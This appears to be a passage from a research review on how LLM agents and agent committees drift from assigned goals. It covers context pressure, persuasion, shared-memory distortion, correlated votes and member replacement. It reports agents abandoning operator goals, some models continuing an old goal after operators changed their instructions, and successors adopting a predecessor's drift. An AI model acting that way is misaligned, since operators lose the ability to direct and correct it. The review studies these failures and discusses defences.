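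In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier answers that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The history changed the chance of a given answer by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much on questions where the model had been uncertain. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. Temkit interprets the change as a pull towards the earlier answers. However, the paper's formula scores such a pull as positive and the reported average is negative, so the direction of the effect is less clear than its size.

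A shift of five percentage points could turn an agent that votes for supplier A 52% of the time into one that slightly favours B, but it hardly matters when one supplier is clearly better.

### Goal drift in a simulated stock market

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) examined in *Technical Report* whether such patterns can override an explicit goal. A single agent managed a portfolio for a fictional firm, and each step covered one quarter. Its instructions told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Some companies suited one goal and some the other, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was following.

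In one condition, news stories and emails argued for the opposite goal without ever ordering the agent to change. In another, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal for a number of quarters and then return to its main one. The researchers compared each test run with a baseline run that had neither complication, and calculated two scores:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

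Here $\phi$ is the share of available money the agent invested in line with its main goal, and $\psi$ is the share of its final portfolio in companies that suited the other goal. The subscript $e$ marks the test run and $b$ marks the baseline. If the agent invests 80% in line with its goal in the baseline and 60% in the test, it scores 0.2 for actions. Because no run can score below zero, chance differences between runs raise the average, so very small scores mean little.

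Pressure alone had a large effect when the instructions simply stated the goal. Four models, from the Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o families, scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal and to ignore the other consideration almost eliminated the drift.

The stronger wording was not enough to prevent drift when agents had to switch goals. Drift increased with the number of quarters they had spent on the temporary goal, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its actions in all 240 of its runs, some of which included 64 quarters on the temporary goal. Agents were generally worse at selling their old holdings than at choosing new ones.

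Arike and colleagues then tested whether drift came from the distance between the instructions and the choice, in which case any filler of the same length should produce it. They replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token, and drift fell on every measure but one. Next they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies and tended to rise most in the models that had drifted most before. This suggests that the agents were continuing a pattern.

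The second test is weaker evidence about goals than about copying. An agent that imitates nonsense can't place any orders, so it gets the maximum drift score whatever goal it would otherwise have pursued. Most of the correlations also weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result "only suggestive evidence".

Newer models resist the pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any model except GPT-4o mini, although several of the others drifted when given the transcript of a model that already had. They also had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its standing instructions to call for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet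 4.5 when it could reason at length before acting.

Accumulated context can also make choices too stable. If the operator of the purchasing committee authorises a new goal, an agent with 15 weeks of orders from A in its context may keep ordering from A.

### Talking and reading

In the stock market, the agent had either been told to pursue the other goal or heard its correspondents argue for it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary reading could also change a model's answers. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that added text $c$ to its context, and then asked the question again. A shift in stated belief is a change in the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, from $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$ to $p(y \mid x, c)$. A shift in behaviour is the same kind of change in the model's choice of action,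 usually the use of a software tool that implies a position. For example, a model might express support for veganism by saying so or by booking a vegan restaurant.

In the intentional conditions, another model tried to change the first model's answers about moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially unsafe requests, either in a debate or through ten rounds of one-sided persuasion. In the non-intentional conditions, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched those figures online, and then answered questions on political issues such as gun control.

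| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

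Persuasion changed up to 72.7% of GPT-5's stated answers. Online research changed 2–11% of stated answers, depending on the model, perhaps because the research agent kept only short excerpts. For GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, stated beliefs mostly changed in the first rounds of persuasion, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer.

The debate figures come from questions on which models often disagree, and the safety questions were ones that one model would answer and the other would refuse. The figures therefore probably overstate how often a debate would change an answer to a typical question. A good argument can also justify changing an answer, so not every shift is a fault.

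Many of the changes in the reading figures cancel out. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 18.4% of its stated answers, but the net shift towards the politics of the text was only 4.5 percentage points, for conservative and progressive texts alike. This implies that more than a third of the changed answers moved away from the text's politics. Some of those may be ordinary variation between runs.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether specific information in the texts caused the shifts. The shifts persisted when they masked the sentences most closely related to each political question. On a small set of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers whether or not the 200 most relevant sentences were masked. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific claims. But Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when it read only those 200 sentences, so in this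 case either part of the text was enough to produce the shift.

Something similar could happen on the purchasing committee. Suppose agent 1 reads a long history of factory shutdowns to write a report on insurance. It learns nothing about A, B or C, but afterwards it gives more weight to security of supply and votes for C. If the change lasts, and C starts to win orders that A would have won, this is preference drift.

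### When several agents flip together

All of these experiments measured single agents, and a vote can either absorb a member's change or pass it on. Suppose all three agents now favour A, and in any week each has a probability of 0.2 of flipping to B. The order goes to B if at least two of them flip. If the flips are independent, the probability is

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

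The committee is then about half as likely to flip as any one member. If the agents always flip together, the committee's probability of flipping is 0.2, and voting gives no protection.

Most real groups will be somewhere in between. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, model failures in a group of three by splitting each agent's failure probability into a shared part and an independent part, and the same method works for flips. Let $p$ be the probability that one agent flips and $\gamma$ the fraction of it due to a shared cause, which flips everyone. Then

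$$s = \gamma p, \qquad q = \frac{p - s}{1 - s}, \qquad P(\text{majority flips}) = s + (1-s)(3q^2 - 2q^3)$$

Here $s$ is the probability of the shared cause and $q$ is each agent's probability of flipping without it. A larger committee benefits only from the independent part:

| Share of flips with a common cause | Three agents | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | 0.020 |
| Half | 0.131 | 0.101 |
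| All | 0.200 | 0.200 |

If half the flips are shared, even a very large committee would flip 10% of the time. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses the same kind of limit to compare adding voters with giving one agent more thinking time. With enough resources, voting is better only if shared failures are rarer than the errors a single agent would still make with unlimited thinking time.

Shared weights alone don't make agents flip at the same time. Three instances of one model might read the same transcript every week and each vote for B one time in five because of random sampling. Their flips would then be independent. Now suppose instead that in one week out of five the transcript contains a passage that makes this model vote for B every time. Each agent still flips 20% of the time, but they all flip in the same weeks, because they read the same passage and their shared weights make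 them respond to it in the same way. These flips are also more likely to last, because the passage may still be in the transcript the next week.

Conversation can make a committee less stable than its members are alone. If each of three agents had an independent 0.2 chance of flipping, and one flip was enough to persuade the other two, the committee would flip with probability $1 - 0.8^3$, or 0.488.

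Joint flips are also harder to notice. When the flips are independent and the order goes to B, one agent still votes for A in 92% of cases, and an operator could treat that dissent as a warning. When the agents flip together, the vote goes from unanimous support for A to unanimous support for B.

Using different models should help, but they may have similar weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or are both accurate. Two related Llama models agreed in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared bias than they seem, because two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would also have perfectly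 correlated errors.

In Tunctürk and colleagues' own test, three models from different developers read chemical hazard statements, and their failures coincided less often than independence would imply. On the harder substances, the two weaker models would have both been wrong in about three of 70 runs if their failures were independent, but the majority vote failed in only one. The test covered nine substances, and all of one model's failures came from a single substance. These studies also concern factual errors, and it is an open question whether agents' preferences flip together to the same extent.

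### Losing the question

A group can also go wrong in a debate because it drifts away from the question. *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of three agents with different expert roles, which discussed a problem for seven rounds and voted on an answer in each. The study scored each answer against a reference solution and defined problem drift as a drop below an earlier round's score.

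| Type of task (Llama 3.1 70B) | Debates that drifted | Drifting debates that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising, paraphrasing and translating | 75–89% | 9–20% |
| Following detailed instructions | 21% | 45% |
| Reasoning and knowledge questions | 7–16% | 19–45% |

The high drift rates for writing tasks are partly due to how the researchers scored them. Slightly worse wording lowers the similarity to a reference text and counts as drift, while a multiple-choice score changes only when the group switches between a right and a wrong answer. Drift on the multiple-choice questions was therefore rarer but more serious.

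Long contexts can't explain these results, because each agent saw only the previous round and the answer that won it. In 99% of debates, the agents agreed within two rounds but had to keep talking. Eight human experts who examined 170 drifting debates found a lack of progress in 35% of them, low-quality feedback in 26% and a lack of clarity in 25%. Typically, the agents repeated each other's arguments and made small changes that left the answer worse.

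A group that loses track of the question may still have the same preferences. Suppose the purchasing committee starts by asking which supplier has the lowest total cost, drifts into arguing about whose contract is clearest, and orders from B on that basis. If the committee chooses A when someone repeats the original question, its view of the suppliers hasn't changed, but if it still chooses B, the discussion has changed how it weighs them. A committee that lost track this way every week would count as drifting because it would reliably order from B, even though repeating the question would be enough to correct it.

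*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) makes a related distinction for single agents. In "binding drift", the goal and the thing it refers to are both in the context, but the agent loses the connection between them. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from later contexts. For example, an agent told to stay with "the supplier agreed in week 1" would show binding drift if it wrongly took this to mean supplier B, and commitment drift if compaction deleted the instruction. Naming supplier A in the instruction would prevent the first error but not the second.

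### Reminders, fresh contexts and steering

Restating the goal is the easiest remedy. *Drift No More?* restated the user's goal at the fourth and seventh turns of a conversation and compared each model's predictions with those of GPT-4.1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level at which the difference settled fell about 14%, from 20.4 to 17.6. In some cases the difference grew again after the reminder. These were short conversations with fairly small models, and the measure covers everything a model might write, so it doesn't show how many choices a reminder would correct. The stock-trading results suggest that a clear goal works well against outside pressure but less well against an agent's own established habits.

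Clearing the context removes those habits. Temkit recommends a fresh context for each judgment. Across eight tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its full history and 68.9 when Wan and colleagues periodically deleted all but the latest turn. Replacing the old turns with a summary gave almost the same score (68.8), so most of the benefit seems to come from removing the old replies.

Compaction is a less dependable way to restore an agent's original character. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied how models' personas drift during long coding sessions. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the average drift barely changed. A summary may preserve an agent's manner even when it leaves out the replies that established it. Deleting the history is also risky for the purchasing committee, which may lose information about the cost of late deliveries along with its habits. The operator can avoid that loss by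 keeping the goal and the reasons for it in the standing instructions.

To reduce problem drift, Becker and colleagues tried adding an agent that gives feedback on the discussion and, separately, rerunning the round that had gone wrong. With Llama 3.1 70B, feedback reduced the number of drifting debates on one knowledge test from 49 to about 40, and rerunning reduced it to about 36. (The paper's headline figure of 31% is for weaker agents.) In these comparisons, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to intervene. Their automatic detector, which doesn't have the answers, found 57% of drifting cases, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. Ending the discussion once the agents agree would be simpler, but it would lose the improvements that some longer debates produce.

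*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* trains a separate model, the steering agent, to supervise the others. The steering agent first quickly estimates whether stepping in would change the outcome. If so, it reasons longer and then intervenes, for example by adding a note or telling an agent to try again. During training, the researchers ran tasks from the same intermediate point with and without an intervention and rewarded the interventions that led to better answers.

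On seven sets of search questions, a single agent scored 42.7 points without supervision. Adding an untrained supervisor to steer it raised the score by 1.8 points, and a trained one raised it by 6.7. In a system with five roles, an untrained supervisor at every handover between agents lowered the score by 7.1 points, while a trained one raised it by 5.3.

These gains are in answer accuracy, and the training used questions with known answers. Similar training for the purchasing committee would require past orders whose true total cost is known. A steering agent can also cause flips across several agents, since one mistaken note at a handover can affect every agent that reads it. A misleading passage in the committee's minutes could also sway the supervisor if it relies on them, so the supervisor should get the operator's goal and the delivery records directly from their source.

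## What does shared memory keep stable, and what does it distort?

A line in the shared supplier file can affect orders months after the instances that wrote and first read it have stopped running. Shared memory can therefore preserve a preference or a mistake throughout a long run.

### From an order to a record and back

In the purchasing committee, the process works like this:

1. Agent 1 votes for A, and the committee orders from A.
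2. An agent records the order in the supplier file, perhaps with a reason.
3. When the file gets long, an agent replaces several old records with a summary.
4. Some weeks later, agent 3 searches the file before voting and gets back the few entries that best match its query.
5. Agent 3 votes partly because of those entries, and the committee's next order becomes a new record.

The committee's orders shape its records, and the records shape its later orders. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, find that errors can enter this kind of loop at three points, when an agent takes in false material, merges or rewrites entries, or retrieves them. The agent then acts on the error and records the result, so agents can later mistake it for evidence. If they only consulted a fixed library, a retrieval error would affect one answer.

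### How records hold a preference steady

A past order can serve as a precedent, but a stated reason is more useful because a later reader can use it to check whether the precedent still applies. If the record says "Buy from A, because each late delivery costs us €60" instead of just "buy from A", agent 1 can work out what kind of news would change the answer. The operator can also keep the goal in a charter that agents can read but not edit, so that agent 1 can look it up if compaction has removed it from context.

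In a simple model, a longer initial record makes the committee's choices much more stable. Suppose the file contains four orders from A and one from B. Each week the committee picks a past order at random, copies it, and adds the new order to the file, a process known as a Pólya urn. A's expected share stays at 80%, but its actual share fluctuates in the early weeks and then settles. The chance that B ends up with more than half of the orders is $0.5^4$, or about 6%, even though no agent has changed its view of the suppliers. If the file starts with 40 orders from A and ten from B, that chance falls to about one in 200,000, because each new order is a much smaller part of the record.

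Even an accurate summary can undo this stability. If an agent condenses the 50 orders into five, four from A and one from B, the proportions stay the same but the committee becomes as easy to sway as a new committee. If the summary is just "we buy from A", the committee can never return to B by copying.

How agents search the file also matters. If the committee draws three past orders and follows the majority, the chance of choosing A rises from 80% to about 90%. Whichever supplier is ahead then tends to gain until it gets nearly every order. These percentages are illustrative, since real agents also look at prices and reasons. But an agent that relies heavily on precedent will behave somewhat like this.

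### Rewriting, searching and forgetting

Lam and colleagues illustrate lossy rewriting with a user who likes mildly spicy food. One summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent then suggests ghost pepper wings. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often summaries distort preferences this way.

Lam and colleagues attribute the change to both compression and intensification, which need different checks. Compression can explain why "mild" disappeared, but not why "loves" and "very" were added. A check for missing details would catch only the omission.

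In a group, rewriting can also change whose preference a record describes. "Agent 2 slightly prefers the finish on B's parts" might become "quality prefers B" and then "B is the preferred supplier". Agents 1 and 3 could mistake the last version for the whole committee's decision.

Selective retrieval can mislead an agent even if every record is accurate. If agent 2 searches for complaints about A's quality, it will find them, and it may not see the far larger number of satisfactory deliveries. Contradictory entries make this worse, because if the file contains both "count late deliveries as a cost" and "go by list price", an agent's vote may depend on which one its search returns.

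Old entries can also remain after the facts have changed. One remedy, which Lam and colleagues adopt, is to give less weight to entries that agents haven't used recently:

$$w(d) = e^{-(d/\eta)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $d$ is the time since an agent last retrieved the entry, $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight falls, and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the curve. With $\eta$ at ten weeks and $\kappa$ at 1, an entry that no agent has retrieved for 20 weeks has a weight of 0.14, while one retrieved a week ago has a weight of 0.90. But the weight reflects how often agents use an entry, not whether it is true. If every agent reads "B is the cheapest" before voting, that entry keeps a high weight indefinitely, while a rarely needed note about the cost of late deliveries loses weight.

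### Tastes that leak into unrelated work

An accurate record can also affect an unrelated choice. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested single agents on 105 invented workplace tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. In each task, the agent had to call a software tool and choose its settings. Its memory contained five or six entries about the user's private life, which were either neutral or showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. For example, a user's habit of skimming novels shouldn't affect whether the agent runs a quick or a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue.

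Across eight models, agents with the biased memories changed 38% to 83% of critical settings from the choice they made without any memory to a worse one. With the neutral memories, they did so for 5% to 12% of critical settings.

Shared vocabulary explains part of the effect. A memory about "economy" travel can push a model towards a setting called "economy". When the researchers gave each task memories written for a different task, which expressed the same trait but shared no words with the new task, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. In Llama 3.3 70B, biased memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to follow the trait, and shifting it back corrected the setting in 49 of 66 cases. The model seems to have treated a personal preference as a general instruction.

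Memory software can introduce the same confusion before the model reads anything. When the researchers gave the preferences in conversation and let three widely used memory frameworks select what to store, the frameworks often dropped the personal setting and kept a general directive. A note that the operator always books the cheapest flight could become "prefers the cheapest option", which would favour B, at €96 a batch. If all three members of the purchasing committee read that version in the same week, their votes could flip together, which majority voting can't prevent.

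These results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers revised each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and they describe the benchmark as a worst-case test. They also compared different memories in a single turn, so the study shows how a lasting change could start but doesn't show that one took place.

The defences were only partly successful. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its rate from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 for neutral memories. A separate filter removed every biased memory from the original tasks. On 50 harder cases, where identifying the relevant memories took some inference, the filter let through 10% of the irrelevant memories and kept only 61% of the relevant ones. Losing so many relevant memories could itself cause drift, for example by hiding the note about late deliveries.

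### When restoring the old text isn't enough

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether undoing an edit to an agent's written self-description also undoes the resulting change in behaviour. The test used a single agent, but agents in some simulated societies can edit their own self-descriptions. The original instructions were to be careful and open about uncertainty, and the edited ones were to be concise and decisive. While the edited description was in force, a user repeatedly asked for fast, confident answers, and the agent decided what to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory in place.

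The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 scored the agent's answers to five workplace dilemmas, including whether to approve a contract with a vague clause, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
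| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Tallam measures what remained with the ratio $(5.4-2.0)/(7.0-2.0) = 0.68$, so about two-thirds of the change survived the reversal.

The experiment is very small, with one model family and five tasks in each condition. The user had also asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. After the reversal, the agent may have been following that stored request, which would be memory working as intended. No condition built up the same memory under the original description, so the experiment can't show whether the edit affected the result.

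Tallam's second experiment collected 240 responses from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks and compared the texts without a judge. After Tallam restored the original description, the responses were still about 80% as far in meaning from the original ones as they had been under the edited description with memory. But the memory was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers Tallam had prepared beforehand, so nothing in the restored agent's input came from the period of the edit. The remaining distance must come from the added text or from ordinary variation between responses. Reading 50 short answers may make a model write short ones, and GPT-4o mini's responses averaged 1,580 characters originally and 575 after the reversal. Tallam acknowledges that this experiment can't establish memory as the mechanism, and plans a larger one that also clears the memory.

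Tallam points out that clearing the memory as well gives the model exactly the input it had at the start. This restores the original probability of every choice. If restoring one part of the system reverses only some of the change, the rest must come from something that wasn't restored.

This is why a reversal test is useful for groups, where a preference can be stored in several places at once. One can adapt Tallam's ratio to a committee's choices:

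$$R = \frac{p_{\text{early}} - p_{\text{restored}}}{p_{\text{early}} - p_{\text{late}}}$$

Each $p$ is the rate at which the committee chooses A over B. In the earlier example of swapping parts, restoring only the old contexts gives $R = (0.90-0.35)/(0.90-0.20) = 0.79$, so most of the change remains. Restoring the shared memory as well brings $R$ down to 0.03.

A group can also undo a repair. Suppose the operator deletes "B is the cheapest" from the supplier file, but agent 2 still has last week's minutes, which contain the line, in its context. Agent 2 may copy the line back into the file. The test should measure the committee's choices immediately after the repair and again some weeks later. It should also include a version that replaces the memory with neutral text of the same length, in case the amount of text affects the choices.

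Tallam argues that an edit becomes harder to reverse the longer it stands, because it has had time to shape more records. That is plausible for a committee that writes new minutes every week, but neither experiment varied the delay before reversal. A researcher could test it by reversing the same edit after one, five and ten weeks in different copies of the committee.

### Groups that settle without agreeing

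Longer memory doesn't necessarily bring a group closer to agreement. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), 16 agents played a game in which two neighbours at a time each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had three neighbours and could see only its own last two, five or ten interactions. There were 432 runs of 1,600 rounds, so the average agent played about 200 times per run.

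In the decentralised networks, any agent could reach any other through a few links. The centralised ones had more tightly connected clusters or longer paths between agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted a run as settled once the number of letters in use stopped rising noticeably above its final level, even if the agents had not all agreed on one letter.

| Network | Interactions remembered | Rounds to settle | Matches in last 50 rounds |
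|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

Longer memory left more competing letters in both types of network. It slowed settling in the decentralised networks but sped it up in the centralised ones. Centralised groups with long memories settled fastest because their clusters quickly became fixed on different letters.

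The rule that best fitted the agents' choices was to choose the letter that recent partners had chosen most often. Under that rule, if an agent's memory contains only the letter C, an agent that remembers two interactions switches to D after meeting two partners who choose D, while one that remembers ten switches after six such meetings. Longer memory therefore helps a local habit survive contact with outsiders. Agents that linked different parts of a network had the most trouble matching their partners, probably because their neighbours followed different habits.

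These results concern coordination between several agents. The group made no joint choice, and no agent had a reason to prefer one letter to another, so the study doesn't measure a collective preference. The agents also had private memories. A shared file would give them all the same history, which might prevent the split or might spread one cluster's early habit to everyone. The main runs used only Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two other models made the same choice in about 95% of 240 sampled decisions, which suggests that individual choices are similar across models but doesn't test whole runs.

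The purchasing committee should measure agreement and stability separately, because three departments that each keep their own supplier file could follow different policies for months while each file looks stable.

### Governing what agents can read and change

Lam and colleagues propose protecting a set of core facts and rejecting any new entry that contradicts them. If the committee protected the sentence "each late delivery costs €60", the check would reject "late deliveries cost nothing". It would probably accept "B is the cheapest", which is true of list prices and doesn't contradict the protected sentence. The check applies only to new entries, so it also wouldn't detect when a summary leaves something out. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that an overly strict check will block legitimate updates.

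The proposal therefore also includes a log that nobody can edit, and the system periodically corrects its working memory against this log. Suppose each rewriting adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$. After $T$ rewritings, the total error could be as large as $T\varepsilon$. If the system corrects its memory every $N$ rewritings, the error stays below about $N\varepsilon$, plus any error the correction itself leaves. With weekly rewriting and a correction every four weeks, the limit after a year is therefore about $4\varepsilon$ plus that leftover error, instead of $52\varepsilon$.

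This argument assumes that the correction works, but a language model may have to make it and could repeat its earlier mistakes. The argument also measures error as a distance in meaning between texts. "A is the cheapest" and "B is the cheapest" may be very close by this measure but lead to different orders. The proposal is conceptual, and Lam and colleagues leave its predictions for others to test.

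*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested a working shared-memory service with three relevant features. Scope limits which agents can read an entry. Provenance records who wrote it and which earlier entries it came from. Supersession marks an entry as outdated when a newer one replaces it. The researchers built both the service and the software that tested it, used a single customer account, and did not compare the service with another system. They measured what happened to the records, but not what agents chose after reading them.

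Provenance did best, with the tests reconstructing all 50 chains of four linked entries and the correct writer at each step. The test software supplied the links between entries, so this shows that the service preserves links, not that agents would record their sources correctly. On the purchasing committee, reliable links could show that "B is the cheapest" came from agent 1 just after a compaction. They could also show that three entries repeating the claim all came from that one vote, so nobody mistakes them for independent evidence.

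Supersession was less reliable. The service correctly marked the older of two conflicting entries as outdated in all 90 cases where it accepted both, but it marked an old entry as outdated in only 98 of the 200 tests overall. A duplicate filter had rejected many of the entries before the service could compare them, partly because contradictory statements often have nearly identical wording. Some of the rejected texts were exact duplicates, so the test material may explain part of the failure. In the purchasing committee, a filter like this could reject "A is late three weeks in ten" because the file already contains "A is late one week in twenty". The committee would then keep buying from A because the new information never entered its file.

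The service also failed to enforce scope consistently, returning a restricted entry in 72 of 164 searches that should not have found it. A separate test found no leaks in 80 searches by agents from other groups, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The service initially did not apply group limits when agents requested an entry directly, but the operators fixed this during the study, and none of 36 later attempts by low-trust agents succeeded. Better scope controls could keep a user's travel preferences out of the supplier file. If they are too narrow, though, agent 1 may never see agent 3's warning about late deliveries.

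New entries also spread quickly. In eight timed tests, another agent in the same group found the new entry on its first search, after a median of 0.8 seconds. That is useful for a delivery update, but a mistaken entry can also reach the whole committee before anyone reviews it.

If newer entries in shared memory always replace older ones, drift can become permanent. After agent 1 loses the sentence about late deliveries, its new entry, "choose suppliers by list price", could replace the older, correct rule. The operator can prevent this by letting agents update prices and delivery records but not the goal, which only the operator can change.

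## Do a group's preferences survive the replacement of its members?

The instances that start a long run rarely finish it. They crash, complete their tasks or fill their context windows, or the operator may replace one with a cheaper model. After a year, the purchasing committee could have the same seats, voting rule and supplier file but none of its original members.

Instance turnover takes three forms. A fresh instance of the same model has the same disposition as the one it replaces, so any lasting change in how it votes must come from a difference in the text it reads. A different model may weigh the same text differently. A new version of the old model may also weigh it differently while keeping a familiar name, and the update may reach all three seats on the same day.

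### How fast a preference wears away

Suppose every agent in a large group prefers supplier A. In each episode, the operator replaces a random 10% of the instances. Each newcomer learns its preference from the instance it replaces and copies it correctly 90% of the time. A newcomer that makes a mistake prefers some other supplier, and nobody who later fills that seat returns to A. Each seat therefore has a 1% chance per episode of losing the original preference, and the expected share of seats that still have it after $t$ episodes is

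$$s_t = (1 - 0.1 \times 0.1)^t = 0.99^t$$

After 50 episodes, the agent in the average seat has been replaced five times, but about 61% of seats are still held by agents that prefer A. That share falls below half around episode 69.

Now suppose that newcomers copy the group's majority instead, with the same accuracy:

$$s_{t+1} = 0.9\,s_t + 0.1 \times 0.9$$

The share settles near 90%. Mistakes still happen but no longer accumulate, because the next newcomer in a seat copies the group rather than the previous member's mistake.

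These results depend heavily on three assumptions:

- **Nobody corrects an inherited mistake.** If newcomers lose a correct preference with probability $e$ and return from a wrong one with probability $c$, the share settles at $c/(c+e)$. With $e$ at 0.1 and $c$ at 0.3, that is 75%, and A keeps its majority even when newcomers copy only their predecessors. A charter that every newcomer reads could have this effect.
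- **Mistakes are independent.** If all the newcomers read the same faulty summary, they may all make the same mistake, and the majority can change much sooner.
- **The group is large.** In a committee of three, where each seat has a 10% chance of replacement per episode, A keeps its majority for 83 episodes on average if newcomers copy their predecessors and about 240 if they copy the committee's majority. Once B has two seats, copying the majority protects B instead.

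*Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, a review of methods for studying how people pass on what they know, draws a similar contrast between transmission chains and replacement designs. In a typical chain, each participant learns from one predecessor and never works alongside them. In a typical replacement design, newcomers join a group and can learn from several experienced members. The purchasing committee resembles a replacement design if it changes one seat at a time. The main experiments on handovers between AI agents use chains, so they may overstate how much such a committee would lose.

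### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Accurate copying does harm if the predecessor has already drifted. Menon and colleagues tested this in the simulated stock market described earlier. They took a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini was supposed to maximise profit but had drifted towards investing in companies with low emissions. They gave the transcript to other models, which managed the fund for ten more quarters with the same goal and under the same pressure. The drift score ran from 0, when all the money was invested according to the assigned goal, to 1, when none was. The researchers calculated the score separately for each quarter, so a successor could recover completely.

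The tested successors were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and both the standard and extended-reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them had resisted the pressure when they managed the fund from the start. After the takeover, only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini adopted the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out.

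Each stock-market experiment used ten random seeds, which varied the available shares and the messages. But every takeover started from the same drifted run, so the test covers only one inherited history. Most models also varied considerably between seeds.

In a harder version, GPT-4o mini first pursued a temporary low-emissions goal for 16 or 32 quarters, then ran the fund for ten more quarters in which it should have pursued profit. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently scored zero after the 16-quarter phase, and only GPT-5.1 did after the 32-quarter phase. Most of the others invested new money for profit but kept the low-emission shares they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered existing investments. On the purchasing committee, a new chair might place every new order with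 A but leave an old contract with B running, which an operator who looked only at new orders would miss.

GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the goal in its instructions said that the budget included money already invested. The other models improved slightly or not at all.

In the goal-reversal test, Qwen3-235B and standard Claude kept pursuing profit after their instructions changed. The same model produced the old history and received the new goal, so a change of model can't explain the failure. The researchers edited the instructions in place without announcing the change, which made the agent's history look like 15 quarters of disobedience. The reasoning version of Claude concluded that it had been "doing the complete opposite of my mandate" and sold its holdings. A new instance that replaces a group member and inherits its transcript could have the same problem.

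A short test of obedience would not have identified the best successors. When the standing instructions called for profit and the next message called for low emissions, both GPT-5 models followed the standing instructions in every run. Qwen3-235B followed them next most often, but it recovered poorly after takeovers. The Gemini models usually followed the message, yet they switched reliably in the goal-reversal test.

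Menon and colleagues repeated the takeovers in a simulated emergency room, using only five seeds. The assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. They measured drift as the share of possible patient pairs in the wrong order. After the equivalent of the 30-quarter takeover, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the models' own values may also have affected the results. In both settings, one agent replaced another, with no other agents present to correct it.

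### Notes about unfinished discoveries

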